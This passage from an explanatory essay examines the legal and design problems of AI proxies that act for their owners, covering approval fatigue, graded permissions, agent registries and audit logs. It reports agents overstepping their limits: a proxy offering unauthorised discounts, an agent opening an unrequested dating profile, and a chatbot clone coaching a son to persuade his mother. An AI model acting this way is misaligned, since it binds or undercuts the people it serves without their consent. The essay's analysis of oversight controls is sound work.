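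Suppose the proxy had offered this client discounts on three earlier jobs and Maya had honoured them all. He would then have had reason to think the proxy could set prices, and even a cautious label might not have changed that. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured the mistaken prices quoted by the company's AI customer service. That was decent and probably good for business, but an owner who does this repeatedly should tell customers that it is an exception. If Maya had written after the first discount that her AI had made a mistake, the client would have had reason to ask her about the next one.

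If she reads the exchange after the fourth offer, says nothing and begins the work, she has probably ratified the price.

Suppose the proxy had refused discounts for a year, and then the vendor replaced its model with a more agreeable one. The client's rights stay the same, because he dealt with Maya and knew nothing about the vendor. Maya's claim against the vendor becomes stronger, especially if it gave no warning or had promised that her settings would carry over. A vendor that had secretly tuned the model to favour certain clients would be in a much worse position than one whose update had an unforeseen side effect. In California, AB 316 would bar the vendor from arguing in its defence that the model acted on its own, but Maya would still have to show that the update caused the discount, and for that she would need a record of which version wrote which message.

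If Maya had still been an employee, the contract would probably have bound her employer, since clients reasonably assume that a team lead can discuss prices. The employer could then ask who had allowed her to delegate that authority to a program. An agent generally needs the principal's permission to delegate a task that calls for judgment, so Maya might be liable for the loss even though she never saw the message.

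### When a proxy goes further than its owner expected

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an agent with OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI model carry out tasks. *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star in February, describes how the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site for AI agents, and began screening potential dates. Luo had not expected this, but he had told the agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms, so it did not act entirely without instructions.

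Under agency law, the agent's authority would depend on what a reasonable assistant would have understood by those words. "Other platforms" literally covers a dating site, but few human assistants would open a dating account for an employer without checking first. The profile described Luo as someone who would take you "on a midnight ride to watch the city lights", and he said it didn't show who he really was. Anyone who met him through it would reasonably have assumed he had approved it.

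The same report found a popular MoltMatch profile that used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. A technology professor told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account. Promises made through the profile could not bind Chong, because apparent authority depends on the conduct of the person represented, and she had done nothing to suggest that the agent acted for her. She still had to try to get the profile removed.

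A proxy can also work against its owner while doing what she built it for. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who travels for work, made a chatbot of herself so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice. She gave it screenshots of their texts, along with documents setting out her values and the family's rules. When her son asked it how to persuade her to let him visit a coffee shop in Chicago, it began by telling him that she valued new experiences. Baldeo told *Business Insider* that she felt she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning", though she also thought it was a clever use of the chatbot.

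Nothing the chatbot said committed Baldeo, who could still refuse. But a client could question Maya's proxy in the same way, asking which arguments usually persuade her or how low a price she has accepted before. Limits on what a proxy may promise don't prevent this, because the proxy can reveal her bargaining position without agreeing to anything.

### Whether people read what they approve

The simplest limit is for the owner to approve every message, as OpenAI's messaging plugin requires by default. Courts generally hold people to documents they sign without reading, so once Maya presses send, the offer is clearly hers. Whether approval prevents mistakes depends on how carefully she reads each message.

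Research on other kinds of approval suggests that people often agree to things without examining them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms included handing over a first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an Android app. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests.

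The Anthropic figure is ambiguous, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Reading a two-line email in one's own name is also easier than reading a privacy policy. Still, attention tends to fall when nearly every item is fine. Suppose Maya's proxy drafts 40 messages a day, one in 50 contains a commitment she would refuse, and she catches 70% of those. She would send one about every four days. If the proxy showed her only the few drafts that mention a price or a deadline, and this led her to catch 95%, she would send one about every 25 days. The improvement depends on the filter finding every risky draft.

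### Matching freedom to the stakes

Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish a proxy's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (whether it can act without being asked). A system that suggests replies unprompted has high autonomy and low authority. Luo's agent had a lot of both. Bonagiri and colleagues grade authority from making suggestions, through limited tasks such as booking appointments, to making commitments and payments. They want separate permission for each step up, so permission to draft Maya's emails should never become permission to accept contracts.

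For Maya's studio, the grades might look like this:

| Task | What the proxy may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from her published price list | Reply by itself | It can search only that list |
| Arrange a meeting | Book by itself, and tell her the same day | It can write only to free slots in her calendar |
| Quote a price or accept a deadline | Draft, then wait | The mail system holds the message until she approves the exact text |
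| Sign a contract or pay a new supplier | Nothing | It has no access to the account |

The limits in the last column work outside the model, so a calendar can reject a booking whatever the model writes. Desai and Riedl place much of their confidence in such controls, because software already deals with other companies through APIs, interfaces that accept only certain requests. Maya's invoicing program, for example, could refuse any quote below her minimum.

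This works better for payments and bookings than for conversation. The invoicing program can't stop the proxy from writing "I can do $8,000" in an email, and that sentence may be enough to bind her. She would need to hold back every message containing a figure and tell clients that only quotes from her invoicing program count.

### Signed permissions and logs

Clients could also check a proxy's limits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, proposes a public registry for AI agents that act for companies. Each entry would tie an agent's cryptographic key to specific permissions, such as committing the company to at most $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail. This goes further than the signed statement Tom's agent might attach to its messages, because the other party could check each transaction against the agent's exact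 limits.

Such a registry would settle many arguments about apparent authority. But Maya would need to limit discounts as well as totals, because her $8,000 offer would fall within a $10,000 cap. A client who could have checked the registry in a second but didn't would also find it harder to convince a court that relying on the proxy was reasonable. That is fair to a purchasing department but harsh on a customer who has never heard of the registry.

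A log is the only protection that still helps after something has gone wrong. To prove that an update caused the discount, Maya would need the client's messages, the proxy's instructions and model version at the time, the passages it retrieved, and a record of whether she approved the reply. The client needs some of these records too, because he may have to prove that the offer came from her proxy and not from an impostor. Bonagiri and colleagues say a log should show whether an action came from the person, the proxy, or the person acting with the proxy's help.

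Complete logs conflict with the privacy of other people whose messages are in the archive. A system that retrieves 50 old passages for each reply would copy them all into the log, including messages from people like Ruth. Maya could instead log a reference to each passage and a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and keep the text only in the archive. If Maya later deleted a message at Ruth's request, the log would still show that the proxy had used it, but nobody could read what it said.
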